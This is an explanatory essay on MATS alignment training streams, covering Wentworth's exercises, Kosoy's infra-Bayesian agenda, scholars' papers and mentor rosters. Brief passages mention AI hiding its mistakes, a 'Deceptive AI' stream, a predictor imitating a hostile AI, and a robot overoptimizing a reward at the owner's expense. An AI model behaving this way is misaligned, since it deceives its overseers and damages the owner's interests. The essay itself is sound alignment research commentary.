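The next step is to look for problems that recur across the branches. In the first two, what people can see and judge differs from what is actually there. The third has a similar problem, the gap between what people do and what they want. Wentworth calls a recurring problem like this a taut constraint, a term from optimization. If a factory has plenty of steel but too few workers, labor is the taut constraint, because hiring raises output and more steel doesn't. He wants newcomers to work on the taut constraints because he thinks most of them otherwise spend years on dead ends or minor subproblems.

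His evidence is that Paul Christiano spent years on other approaches, then began alternating between building proposals and breaking them, and within months had reached the problem that Wentworth also considered central. That is one case, and Wentworth was judging Christiano's earlier work by his own view of which problems matter. The exercise may also push people toward his conclusion. Before the second round, the winter group's suggested reading was Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and Wentworth's own posts on why popular strategies fail. People who have just read the same objections will probably repeat them. A fairer test would be to give the exercise to groups with different reading and see whether the same problems still appeared in their trees.

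In the summer, about 15 people built one giant tree together as a nested list. Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

### What the trainees found hard

Rohan and several others struggled most with the experiments. He didn't get far with the digit network on either of the two days the group spent on it, and took this as a sign that he might need to improve. He also had trouble finding good analogies for some alignment proposals, and his instrument ideas didn't interest him much. He never finished his written explanation of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Another trainee replied that the group seemed to have struggled with the same exercises.

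Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. He had since recorded lectures on applied linear algebra, drawing on what had confused the group, but too late for them to use. He thought he had taken the wrong approach only in the workshop on conjectures, where he hadn't stressed enough that a conjecture needs one set of properties that people assume and another that they derive.

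His example from the summer shows the difference. Someone wants ten friends at a party on a particular night. If each friend picked one of seven nights at random, the chance that all ten would choose the right one would be 1 in 7¹⁰, or about 1 in 282 million. The host therefore sends invitations, which have to agree with one another. "Agreement" can be defined as all ten invitations naming the same night, but that is only a definition. A claim can be made by assuming that every friend comes on the night their invitation names and that all ten come on the same night. It follows that the invitations agree. This is trivial to prove, but it has both parts, and a theorist could then try to weaken the assumptions until the result applies to anything that steers the world toward an unlikely outcome.

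Wentworth thought that thirty hours was too little to produce researchers with skills like his own. He estimated that this would take about a year, including much more technical study and practice on famous hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems himself, including the Collatz conjecture and fast integer factorization, trying to solve them outright. He said he didn't know whether the workshops taught lasting skills or how often people should repeat them, only that people reported getting a lot from doing each one once.

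That is still his most direct assessment of the method. He linked to the post in his December 2024 criticism of the field, but he doesn't seem to have published a later evaluation of the three-person teams. It is unclear whether he still mentors at MATS.

### Testing a definition of an agent

Three MATS scholars, Jeremy Gillen, Thomas Larsen and a co-author posting as JamesH, wrote *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* after two weeks of discussing what makes alignment hard. They were probably one of Wentworth's teams, since there were three of them and they had spent those weeks much as he recommends. IBP is infra-Bayesian physicalism, part of Vanessa Kosoy's theory, but Kosoy was evidently not their mentor. She learned of the project by reading the post and offered to discuss it privately if they were serious.

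They wanted to know whether Kosoy's mathematics could identify the agents in a model of the world and work out what each one wants. Her definition scores a program by comparing what it does with what randomly chosen policies would do, where a policy is a complete rule for acting. Given a goal *U*, the score *g* is the negative logarithm of the share of random policies that do at least as well as the program. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, *g* is 10 bits. The probability that the program is pursuing *U* is then proportional to

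2^(*g* − *K*),

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*.

Suppose the program plays chess (the numbers here are invented). The goal "win" takes 30 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2⁵⁰ does as well, so *g* is 50 and the weight is 2²⁰. The goal "move pieces around" takes only 10 bits, but every policy achieves it, so *g* is 0 and the weight is 2⁻¹⁰. "Win" is therefore about a billion times as likely. Without the length term, anything could count as a brilliant agent whose goal is to do exactly what it did. If writing out the whole game takes 200 bits and one random policy in 2¹⁸⁰ would match it, that goal gets a weight of only 2⁻²⁰.

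The team had about a month. They planned to study and explain the theory first, then invent simple agents and check on paper whether the definition handled them. After that they hoped to build a working system that learns people's goals by watching them, and they expected its first few versions to fail. One reader joked that he didn't understand what they planned to test but that it sounded like a great project. Kosoy told them that reaching real-world demonstrations would take many people many years, and advised them to pick a first step. No program can compute *K* for every goal, so any real test would also need an approximation.

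The proposal contains no results, and its influence on later work is hard to trace. As training, it did what Wentworth asked, since the team went straight to a problem they considered central. It also shows the risk of having newcomers do that on a four-week deadline.

### Rotating a neural network

Garrett Baker's résumé lists Wentworth as his MATS mentor from June to September 2022. Changing one number inside a neural network usually changes nearly everything in the next layer, which makes it hard to see what any part is for. In a post, Baker wondered whether rotating the network's parameters would make it look simpler.

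His method inserts a rotation between two layers, followed by its inverse. The two cancel, so the network's output is unchanged, but a researcher can describe the numbers between the layers along the rotated axes. Baker looked for the rotation that gives the sparsest Jacobian, the table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. An entry of zero means that the input has no effect on that output. He scored each table by summing −1/(|*a*| + 0.1) over its entries *a*, with lower scores being better.

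In a layer with two inputs and two outputs where every entry is 0.71 or −0.71, each input affects both outputs. The four entries score about −1.2 each, for a total of about −5. If the layer only turns its inputs by 45 degrees, rotating the outputs back gives a table with two 1s and two 0s, so each input affects a single output. Each 1 scores −0.9 and each 0 scores −10, for a total of about −22. Baker preferred this score because it heavily rewards exact zeros, whereas more common measures also reward numbers that are merely small.

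Baker tried this on a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. In his preliminary results, the middle layer's table became much sparser, while the first and last layers hardly improved. He called the method the most obvious thing nobody seemed to have tried. He thought it might be the start of something fundamental, though it wasn't fundamental itself.

The most serious objection came from a reader who suspected that networks store more features than they have neurons, which is known as superposition. Rotating a 100-dimensional space always gives 100 axes, so if a layer stores 300 features in that space, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Baker conceded that the reader was probably right, but thought a sparser view might still help. Another reader suggested finding the best rotation separately for two neighboring stretches of the network, then checking whether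 both give the same axes for the layer they share. A match would suggest that the axes reflect real structure in the network. Baker liked the idea but doubted that the axes would match.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity to study large language models. They train an extra network to re-describe a component's inputs and outputs with only a few active features at a time, and make the Jacobian between the two descriptions sparse as well. Such networks can use more features than there are neurons, which avoids the problem with rotations. There is no known link between the two projects, so the resemblance supports Baker's instinct but isn't evidence that he influenced the later work. Baker's work, the clearest documented product of Wentworth's summer stream, is empirical research, because its evidence comes from a trained network.

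### Factored sets, from pictures to theorems

The piece with the best-documented later history started in the winter training. Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (2022) explains a theory of causality by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. Wache credits a distillation workshop that Wentworth led at MATS, though this doesn't establish whether he was also her research mentor. The post appeared on December 11, about two weeks after Rohan's writing week, and may well have begun as that week's assignment.

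Garrabrant's theory breaks a set of possibilities into independent factors, much as 6 breaks into 2 × 3. Wache draws the possibilities as colored shapes. If a collection has exactly one blue square, one blue circle, one orange square and one orange circle, then color and shape are its factors. The *history* of any other property is the set of factors needed to work it out. One property comes before another if the second's history contains all the factors in the first's and at least one more.

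She then uses this to find a cause in data where the usual method can't. An experiment produces two bits, X and Y, with these probabilities:

| X | Y | Probability | X and Y differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | no |
| 0 | 1 | 9% | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 81% | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | no |

X and Y are clearly related, since X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only 1 of every 82 cases where Y is 0. A standard causal analysis of the two bits can't determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Wache adds a third variable, Z, which is 1 when the bits differ. The bits match in one case out of ten whether X is 0 (1 of 10) or 1 (9 of 90), so X and Z are independent and can serve as the factors. Determining Y requires both factors, while determining X requires only X. X therefore comes before Y, and Wache concludes that X causes Y.

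A reader objected with a short program that picks Y first, lets it influence X, and produces the same table. Wache agreed, but pointed out that the program works only with exactly the right numbers. In it, X is 1 half the time when Y is 1. If that half is changed to nine-tenths, the bits match in 36% of cases when X is 0 and 17% when X is 1, so X and Z are no longer independent. If X and Z are separate causes of Y, they stay independent whatever their probabilities. Her conclusion therefore assumes that independence in the data isn't a coincidence. Another reader questioned whether she could assume this about a variable she had built for the purpose, since the theorem usually cited in support applies to linear models with randomly chosen coefficients. I think that objection stands. With real data, it is also impossible to tell exact independence from near independence.

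Wache's post is now part of the online series *Finite Factored Sets*, and two years after writing it she was one of three joint first authors on the paper with the gas example. In that paper, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables have separate histories exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers what happens after someone learns a new fact, which can make separate histories overlap. For example, two coin flips have separate histories, but anyone who learns that the coins match can work out one result from the other.

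This lets the theory handle abstractions that ordinary causal diagrams can't. In the gas, the individual energies don't help predict the thermometer reading once the average is known, and the average doesn't help once the individual energies are known, because it follows from them. In any causal diagram, those two facts together would imply that the thermometer reading is independent of the gas. No causal diagram can therefore represent all the relationships correctly, but a factored model can include both the energies and their average.

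Garrabrant had conceived the theory and proved its main theorem before Wache wrote about it, and Matthias Mayer later found a more elegant proof. Wache worked out how the theory relates to standard causal diagrams, formalized proofs, and wrote most of the paper, including its examples and figures. Leon Lang, whom she had thanked for feedback on the pictures, developed the exposition of the main proof. An hour a day of workshops can't have taught Wache or Lang the mathematics, but Wache's work on the paper was close to the job Wentworth had in mind for a distillitator, and it brought her into a theorist's project as a co-author.

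## Vanessa Kosoy's streams: the mathematics and the results

Wentworth was looking for concepts that different minds share, whereas Kosoy asks how well an agent can do in a world it only partly understands. Her tools come from learning theory, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove how fast an algorithm can learn and how much its mistakes will hurt its performance. MATS describes her learning-theoretic agenda as aiming for a foundational theory of agents that are roughly rational but have limited computing power. With such a theory, researchers could write down what they assume about an AI system and prove how it would behave. The objections in Wentworth's game tree, such as "the AI may learn to hide its mistakes", are informal by comparison, so nobody can check whether they follow from a set of assumptions.

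*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research program, also describes an alignment method called Physicalist Superimitation (PreDCA in earlier posts), which she presents as a hypothesis. The AI would find its user among the programs running in the world, infer what the user values, and act on those values. The formula used in the last section to rate the chess program's possible goals is part of the same theory.

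### Cohorts and headcounts

Kosoy mentored scholars in the winters of 2022–23 (cohort 3.0) and 2023–24 (cohort 5.0). She joined 5.0 at the last moment, so the original announcement didn't include her, as she explained in *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023). She had also been planning internships in Israel for people interested in the agenda, but the war postponed them indefinitely, so she suggested that anyone who had considered them apply to MATS instead.

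That post calls cohort 5.0 "Winter 2023", but her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) are from a "Winter 2024" cohort. She posted the lectures in October 2024, before the next winter program began, so both labels must refer to 5.0.

There is no published headcount for either cohort, so the names on finished work give only a minimum. The 3.0 scholars included David Matolcsi and Yegreg, apparently Gergely Szűcs. The 5.0 scholars named on finished work are Ali Cataltepe and, judging by the date of the post, one who writes as hannagabor. That makes at least four people over two winters, and probably at least one more from 3.0, since one of that stream's posts has several authors. When Kosoy planned her own program in 2025, she pointed applicants to five projects by her past MATS scholars, which also suggests small cohorts.

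She may have mentored again later. In a comment on her reading list, apparently written in the winter of 2024–25, she said she kept using the list with her MATS scholars. No results from a later cohort have turned up.

### Planning for the worst case in a set

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis about the world a weight, shifts the weights as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best average payoff. This works well if one of the hypotheses is exactly true. If a forecaster starts by giving the true hypothesis a weight of 1 in 1,024, their total error will never exceed that of someone who knew the truth all along by more than 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, its weight is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

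A real agent's hypotheses can't include a complete description of the world, because the world is bigger than the agent and contains it. Learning theorists call this non-realizability. Kosoy told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel, is a mathematical framework for dealing with this problem.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. It uses the set of all probability distributions that fit the partial description, where a Bayesian would use a single distribution. Statisticians call this a credal set. The full theory uses infradistributions, which, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains, generalize credal sets just as credal sets generalize single distributions. Credal sets are enough to follow most of the scholars' work.

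An agent with a credal set *C* can't calculate its average payoff, since each distribution in the set gives a different one. It looks at the lowest of them instead and chooses the policy *π* with the largest value of

min over *P* in *C* of E[*U* | *P*, *π*],

where *U* is the payoff and E is its average if *P* is the true distribution.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.4 and a risky one pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows only that the chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7. The safe option is worth 0.4 under every distribution in the set. The risky option's expected value ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so its worst case is 0.3, and the agent takes the safe option. A Bayesian has to settle on an average chance of winning. If that is 0.5, the risky option is worth 0.5 and the Bayesian takes it.

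The Bayesian does better whenever the true chance is above 0.4, which is three-quarters of the range. The infra-Bayesian gives up that money in return for a guarantee. This can be a bad trade in a casino with published odds, but it makes more sense if the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 represents something the agent can't model, such as an opponent who may be cleverer. The chance may also change from round to round, so seventy wins in the first hundred rounds don't rule out a 0.3 chance on the next.

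A worst-case rule alone can be too pessimistic to guide a choice. If the set included a world in which a meteor destroys everything, both options would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The theory avoids this by letting an agent hold several credal sets at once and give each a weight. With a weight of 0.1 on the meteor and 0.9 on the original set, the safe option scores 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and the risky one 0.27. The meteor adds 0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice.

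### Regret

Learning theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, the payoff it loses by having to learn things. In the infra-Bayesian version, the comparison is with an agent that knows from the start which credal set is correct. If that agent can guarantee an average of *V* per round, then the learner's regret after *T* rounds is

*T* × *V* − (the learner's worst-case expected total).

Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the risky option's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7 or between 0.5 and 0.9. The best guarantee is 0.4 in the first case, from the safe option, and 0.5 in the second, from the risky one. A sensible agent starts with the risky option and keeps a running average of its results. While the average stays around 0.5 or higher, the agent has no reason to switch, even if the first range is correct, because it is getting more than the 0.4 the safe option guarantees. If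 the average falls clearly below 0.5, the second range is probably wrong, and the agent switches to the safe option for good.

If the risky option averaged only 0.3 points and the learner took 100 rounds to notice, it would lose 100 × 0.1 = 10 points by testing it. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a thousandth of a point per round. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this loss for every environment that fits the hypotheses. A typical bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, so a hundred times as many rounds would allow only ten times as much regret.

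Infra-Bayesianism can guarantee a learner's performance even in a world too large to model. The learner only has to find a partial description that holds, rather than the true distribution, and then do as well as that description allows. A less specific description gives a weaker guarantee, and one as vague as "the chance is between 0 and 1" gives none, even though it is always true.

### Agents inside the universe

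All of this still treats the agent as separate from its environment, receiving observations and sending back actions. The brute-force solution to the diamond problem had the same flaw. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by Kosoy and Appel, removes this separation. Its hypotheses cover both the physical state of the world and the results of computations, including results the agent doesn't know yet. An operation called the bridge transform then works out, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running. The agent can find itself by looking for its own program among them, and it could look for its user in the same way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren, describes the underlying philosophy as the view that something exists if the universe runs the right computation anywhere, in any way.

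### Fifteen books and an hour a week

Newcomers need a lot of mathematics before they can contribute to any of this. As more people asked Kosoy for a reading list, she put together a standard one. She shared it privately before publishing it in November 2023 as *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, noting that she hadn't read every entry from cover to cover. The list starts with about fifteen books, mostly a few chapters of each, covering computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and category theory, then learning theory and the mathematics of repeated decisions. It continues with six research papers on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), two works on agent foundations, and finally the agenda itself.

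According to MATS, her scholars had a one-hour group video call each week, detailed feedback on drafts, and a Slack workspace where she usually replied within a day or two. She also gave the 5.0 scholars a series of lectures, but these did not cover infra-Bayesian physicalism, which scholars had to learn from the original articles or from talks such as AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). A set of exercises and a beginners' video series came out in September 2022, two months before her first cohort started, but there is no record of whether she assigned them.

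According to *SERI MATS Program*, the 3.0 schedule allowed 60 to 120 hours for online training, followed by eight weeks at forty hours a week, for a total of 440 hours at most. At ten minutes per page, a scholar could read about 700 pages of a dense textbook in 120 hours, with no time left for exercises. Only people who already know most of the material could manage fifteen books, so Kosoy's insistence on applicants who had already proved original theorems looks like a practical necessity.

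It is unclear how long scholars took to learn the existing theory. The earliest substantial posts linked to the stream, from February 28, 2023, are reviews of that theory. They appeared sixteen weeks after the training began and four days after the main program ended, which suggests that learning the theory took up most of the program.

### Results from the first cohort

Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, which assesses the whole approach, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which compares the guarantees the two theories provide. LessWrong includes both in *MATS Program*, its list of posts connected with the fellowship. A non-technical introduction and an objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism followed in April. Most of this work is exposition and criticism, which is valuable in a field that few people know well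 enough to criticize. On her MATS page, Kosoy recommended the critical review to applicants.

Yegreg wrote a short piece on quantum logic during the cohort's research sprint and followed it a year later with the more ambitious *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024). Kosoy posed the question behind the paper and supplied several of its core ideas. Physicists agree on how to calculate the results of quantum experiments but disagree about what the calculations describe. Yegreg outlines an answer in terms of which computations the universe runs, with theorems and worked examples.

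Sets of distributions suit quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for each measurement a physicist could make but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together. If two incompatible yes-or-no measurements each have a 50% chance of yes, any chance of "yes to both" from 0 to 50% is consistent with those probabilities. A credal set can include every value in that range, whereas a Bayesian would have to pick one.

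The theorems in Yegreg's article show that infra-Bayesian physicalism can yield definite results about the physics of our universe, which matters because the theory is supposed to locate agents in that universe. Yegreg describes the framework as still somewhat tentative, and an interpretation of quantum mechanics is far from a guarantee about an AI. It is also unclear whether the work was a MATS project. The article appeared during MATS 5.0, but its only known link to the program is Yegreg's earlier place in MATS 3.0. It may be the work Kosoy had in mind in October 2023, when she wrote that her first cohort's most impressive result was still unpublished.

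*Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), written during MATS, reports a failed attempt to develop a logic that Kosoy had suggested, in which the meaning of each sentence is a credal set. "A and B", for example, would mean the set of distributions that belong to both A's set and B's. Such a logic would let researchers build complicated hypotheses from simple parts and measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of its formula.

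Kosoy had already noticed that some of the operations weren't continuous. A tiny change in the input could cause a jump in the output, so a learner whose estimates are always slightly off couldn't rely on the logic. For example, consider the intersection "A and B", where A is "this coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time" and B is "exactly 50.1%". No distribution fits both, so "A and B" is a contradiction. If B's figure changes to 50%, "A and B" becomes a consistent hypothesis, but moving the figure by even a billionth makes it a contradiction again.

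The paper works through examples and tries several mathematical settings in which the operations might behave better, but none worked. It doesn't prove that a solution is impossible, so the question is still open, though the next person to try it can skip those settings.

### Results from the second cohort

The clearest case of new theorems is *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (2024), by Cataltepe and Kosoy. The paper names MATS 5.0, and a forum version also mentions a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports such research.

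The problem concerns automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states they are in. Known algorithms for learning an environment of this kind take time that grows with the number of states, which can be huge even if the rule behind the environment is short. One such short rule is "the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1". An automaton that reads from left to right gets no signal that the end is coming, so it has to store the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or just over a million.

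Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore want to measure an automaton by how hard it is to describe. They use String Machines, an existing framework for building automata from smaller components. Researchers can draw the result as a string diagram, with boxes for the components and wires for what passes between them. Mathematically, the components are transformations between categories, which are collections of objects with rules for combining the maps between them.

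The framework had no general way to limit how long a machine would run or how much output it would produce. For instance, a machine that doubled its output each time it read a symbol would go from one character to over a billion after thirty symbols. Cataltepe and Kosoy give every element a size or cost and allow only operations that respect the ordering of those costs. They then prove limits on running time for machines with finitely many states and no randomness.

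These basic results make the framework usable, but they don't include an algorithm that learns an environment from its short description, which was the reason for wanting such a language. They also don't cover machines that involve chance, as most environments do. In February 2025, Kosoy still listed string machines as an available project, along with string diagrams for credal sets.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) is closer to an exposition. During a MATS scholarship, hannagabor wrote it to turn a rough draft of Kosoy's into something other researchers could work from. It describes how learning agents could come to cooperate in a game they play many times. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The proposed algorithm is supposed to lead the players to a Pareto-optimal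 outcome, in which neither could do better without the other doing worse.

The method resembles that of the learner with the safe and risky options, which began with the more hopeful hypothesis and gave it up only when the results fell short. Suppose two agents divide ten coins every round and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. Each starts by demanding all ten. If they take turns lowering their demands by one, they reach five each after ten cuts and can stop. This outcome is Pareto-optimal because no coins are wasted. The same would be true if one agent had made eight of the ten cuts and ended up with two coins, so an agent that gives in slowly can get most of the coins.

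The post claims that the algorithm "arguably" leads to such outcomes and invites others to look for a general proof. A later review, posted alongside *Infra-Bayesian haggling* on the Alignment Forum, judged the ideas new as far as the reviewer knew, though somewhat similar to earlier algorithms in which players adjust their aspirations. The reviewer thought the ideas might be key to understanding how several agents interact, but said "the jury is still very much out".

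Between May and December 2025, Brittany Gelb published five main articles explaining infra-Bayesianism from the beginning, with separate posts for many of the proofs. They may now be the best introduction for newcomers who know some mathematics, but no available record connects Gelb or the series to MATS, so her work doesn't count as output of Kosoy's streams.

The two cohorts therefore produced one paper of new theorems with a confirmed link to MATS, or two if Yegreg's article counts. The rest of their output is exposition, criticism and a documented dead end. This roughly matches Kosoy's 2025 plan, which described a typical project as taking an existing idea and explaining it more fully or rigorously than anyone had so far, "possibly proving some basic mathematical results". Her scholars showed that they could carry out research at this level, but Kosoy supplied the original idea in nearly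 every case, so there is little evidence about whether they could find problems of their own.

### Is it worth the effort?

The most common complaint about infra-Bayesianism is that it takes too much work to learn. One reader who had seen people try told Kosoy that she and Appel kept making their explanations too advanced. In March 2023 Wentworth, who is comfortable with abstract mathematics, offered $500 to anyone who could explain the theory in the language of game theory. LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes at least eight attempts by different people to explain it from scratch. That many attempts show interest in the theory, but also that the earlier ones hadn't made it easy enough to learn.

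Kosoy has mostly responded by trying to make the material easier to learn. In March 2022, before her first cohort, she advertised a job for someone to communicate the theory, and she later published the reading list and lectures. She hasn't lowered the requirements for doing research on it, and probably couldn't, since researchers need to understand the existing proofs to extend them.

In April 2023, Matolcsi objected to the mathematics of infra-Bayesian physicalism. Using the bridge transform, an agent can establish that the universe runs some computation, but can never rule one out. If the agent wants to prevent a computation that amounts to a mind in pain, the worst case includes that computation whatever the agent does, so this preference gives it no reason to choose one action over another. Only preferences in favor of computations can affect its choices. Kosoy calls this the monotonicity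 principle, and Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism leads to it naturally and that this is a problem.

The objection seems serious for a theory meant to let an AI learn what people value, since most people would rather a suffering mind didn't exist. Kosoy agrees that it is the strongest objection to the formalism. She has said that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange, but that the theory is still her best guess. Ogren's 2025 article considers a version of the theory without the principle.

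Critics can also fairly say that the theorems are far from any real AI system. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), her master's thesis, Kosoy proved regret bounds for a simple kind of repeated choice, such as the one between the safe and risky options, in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. The hypotheses can involve many unknown quantities, and the bound depends on how many. She and Appel slightly improved the bound in a 2025 paper. She regards the thesis result as evidence that infra-Bayesianism is viable, because learning from worst-case sets could have turned out to need impossible amounts of data. But nobody has yet found an algorithm for this setting that runs in a reasonable time. A language model that holds a conversation or writes software is in a far more complicated situation, where each step depends on what came before.

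In response to the charge of remoteness, Kosoy said in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023) that laws to delay dangerous AI would only buy time, and that developing theoretical foundations was the most important use of that time. She also thought more time was left than many people worried about AI believed. By her account, MIRI had turned to public outreach and policy because its leaders no longer expected to have enough time to develop the theory.

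Her argument is a good reason for somebody to work on foundations, but it is less helpful for choosing between her foundations and anyone else's. It also depends heavily on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. A theory that takes many people many years is reasonable to pursue if powerful AI is decades away, but if it is a few years away, the scholars' results will probably come too late to matter unless research speeds up enormously.

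### CORAL

Kosoy now leads a research group called CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Her profile in mid-2025 also listed her as director of AI research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, working on the same research. Her undated funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, gives CORAL's main subjects as learning that exploits how the world is built from parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions among several agents. Cataltepe's string machines fit the first subject and hannagabor's haggling fits the last, so the scholars' topics have remained central to her work.

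When Kosoy wrote the appeal, CORAL consisted of her and Appel, and none of the scholars were on the team. It had spent about $400,000 in the past year, from sources that included the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, MIRI and two other funds for work on long-term risks. She asked for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

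Kosoy had reported in October 2023 that one scholar from her first cohort held a long-term position working on the agenda. By the time she wrote the appeal, that person must have either left or been working outside CORAL. In January 2026 she was recruiting again, this time through PIBBSS, another research fellowship, and told applicants that exceptional fellows might get a paid fellowship at CORAL afterwards if funding allowed.

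## Other theorists' streams and theory's share of the program

Wentworth and Kosoy led a minority of MATS's theory streams. The table lists every theory mentor who appears on a known list, along with the total number of mentors in that cohort. Borderline streams use a good deal of theory but draw, or probably draw, their main evidence from trained models.

| Cohort | Theory streams | Borderline streams | All mentors |
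|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, winter 2021–22 | Hubinger | None | 1 |
| 2.0, summer 2022 | Hubinger; Wentworth | Unknown | 7 |
| 3.0, winter 2022–23 | Wentworth; Kosoy; Soares and Hebbar; Clifton | Hubinger | 17 |
| 4.0, summer 2023 | Wentworth; Clifton | Hebbar | 15 |
| 5.0, winter 2023–24 | Kosoy; Clifton; Oesterheld; Dalrymple | Hoogland; Murfet | 20 or 23 |
| 6.0, summer 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | About 40 |
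| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | Possibly Kosoy | Unknown | Unknown |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9.0, winter 2025–26 | Butlin | Riechers and Shai; Hoogland; Murfet | At least 46 |
| 10.0, summer 2026 | At least Demski and ARC | Unknown | 100 |
| 11.0, autumn 2026 | Six on the Theory track page | Two on the same page | Unknown |

Some listed mentors had no scholars. In summer 2023, one mentor found no applicant good enough. Richard Ngo, who studies how groups of agents behave, took part in the winter 2022–23 training but accepted nobody for the research that followed. The total for winter 2023–24 is uncertain because *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives both 20 and 23.

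Wentworth was one of ten mentors who returned for summer 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, so he was listed as a mentor for at least three cohorts. He wasn't listed for the next winter. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* lists the 46 mentors confirmed by July 2025 for the winter 2025–26 cohort, and neither he nor Kosoy is among them. No stream on the 2026 Theory track page matches Wentworth's or Kosoy's agenda.

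### Hubinger's scholars and predictive models

Johannes Treutlein was one of Hubinger's scholars in summer 2022. According to MATS's page *Johannes Treutlein*, that summer led to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which he wrote with Hubinger and others. The paper treats a language model as a text predictor, which people might be able to use safely if they choose carefully what it predicts. For example, someone who wants help with alignment could give the model the title page of a paper by a good researcher and have it predict the rest.

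The danger is that the model may predict what another AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs write 1% of papers, and that a paper as brilliant as the one requested comes from one human paper in 10,000 and one AI paper in ten. The chance that an AI wrote it is then

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 91%.

Hubinger and his co-authors suggest describing circumstances in which a human author is more likely. If the title page gives a year when AIs wrote only one paper in 100,000, the chance that an AI wrote the paper drops to about 1%. But that chance rises again as the requested paper becomes more brilliant.

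Treutlein's paper on scoring rules, which appeared at the UAI conference in 2023, deals with forecasts that can change what they predict. MATS describes the paper as a follow-up.

Hubinger's stream had become "Deceptive AI" by winter 2022–23. Kidd later described Hubinger's mentoring as work on alignment evaluations, which test models for bad behavior. MATS's description of a large empirical stream for summer 2026 mentions an "Evan" who pitches projects. This is apparently Hubinger, the program's first theory mentor, which would mean he now supervises experiments.

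### Optimizing less

Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar ran the MIRI stream whose application sheet included the diamond problem. MATS lists Thomas Larsen as Wentworth's scholar in summer 2022 and Soares's the following winter. This makes it more likely that Larsen, Jeremy Gillen and JamesH were one of Wentworth's teams when they proposed to test Kosoy's definition of an agent.

Gillen also wrote *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), but it is unclear who mentored that work. Wentworth is a reasonable guess because of the earlier project, and Hebbar is another because Kidd later grouped him with Gillen and three others as doing "empirical agent foundations" at MIRI.

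The title claims that an AI that optimizes less aggressively can do well with a less accurate description of what people value. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, shows how this could work. Suppose an AI scores 1,000 plans, and a scoring mistake gives a terrible plan the highest score. An AI that takes the top plan will choose the terrible one. An AI that picks at random from the 100 best-scoring plans has only a 1% chance of choosing it. If people can accept a 5% risk, the scoring can be wrong about up to five of those 100 plans, whereas for the first AI it has to be right about the top plan.

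But a random plan from the top tenth may not be very good. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, the AI has to choose from a far smaller group to have much chance of finding one, which removes most of the protection.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by the scholar Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, proposes another way of optimizing less. Goodhart's law predicts that optimizing an imperfect measure beyond some point leads to worse results on the real goal. The paper gives a geometric explanation of why this happens. MATS lists it among the summer 2023 papers but doesn't name Karwowski's mentor.

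Suppose a robot gets a reward for each kilogram of dirt it removes, while its owner values the dirt removed minus any damage to the furniture. The robot can remove 1 kilogram without damaging anything, but removing the remaining half kilogram causes one unit of damage. As training raises the reward from 0 to 1.5, the value to the owner rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.5.

On a graph of dirt against damage, training first moves straight in the direction of the reward. At 1 kilogram it reaches the limit of harmless cleaning and turns by about 63 degrees. The owner's goal is 45 degrees from the direction of the reward. A designer who knows that angle, but not which side the goal is on, has to allow for the new path being 108 degrees from the goal. Because that is more than 90 degrees, further training could make things worse, so the designer should stop at the turn.

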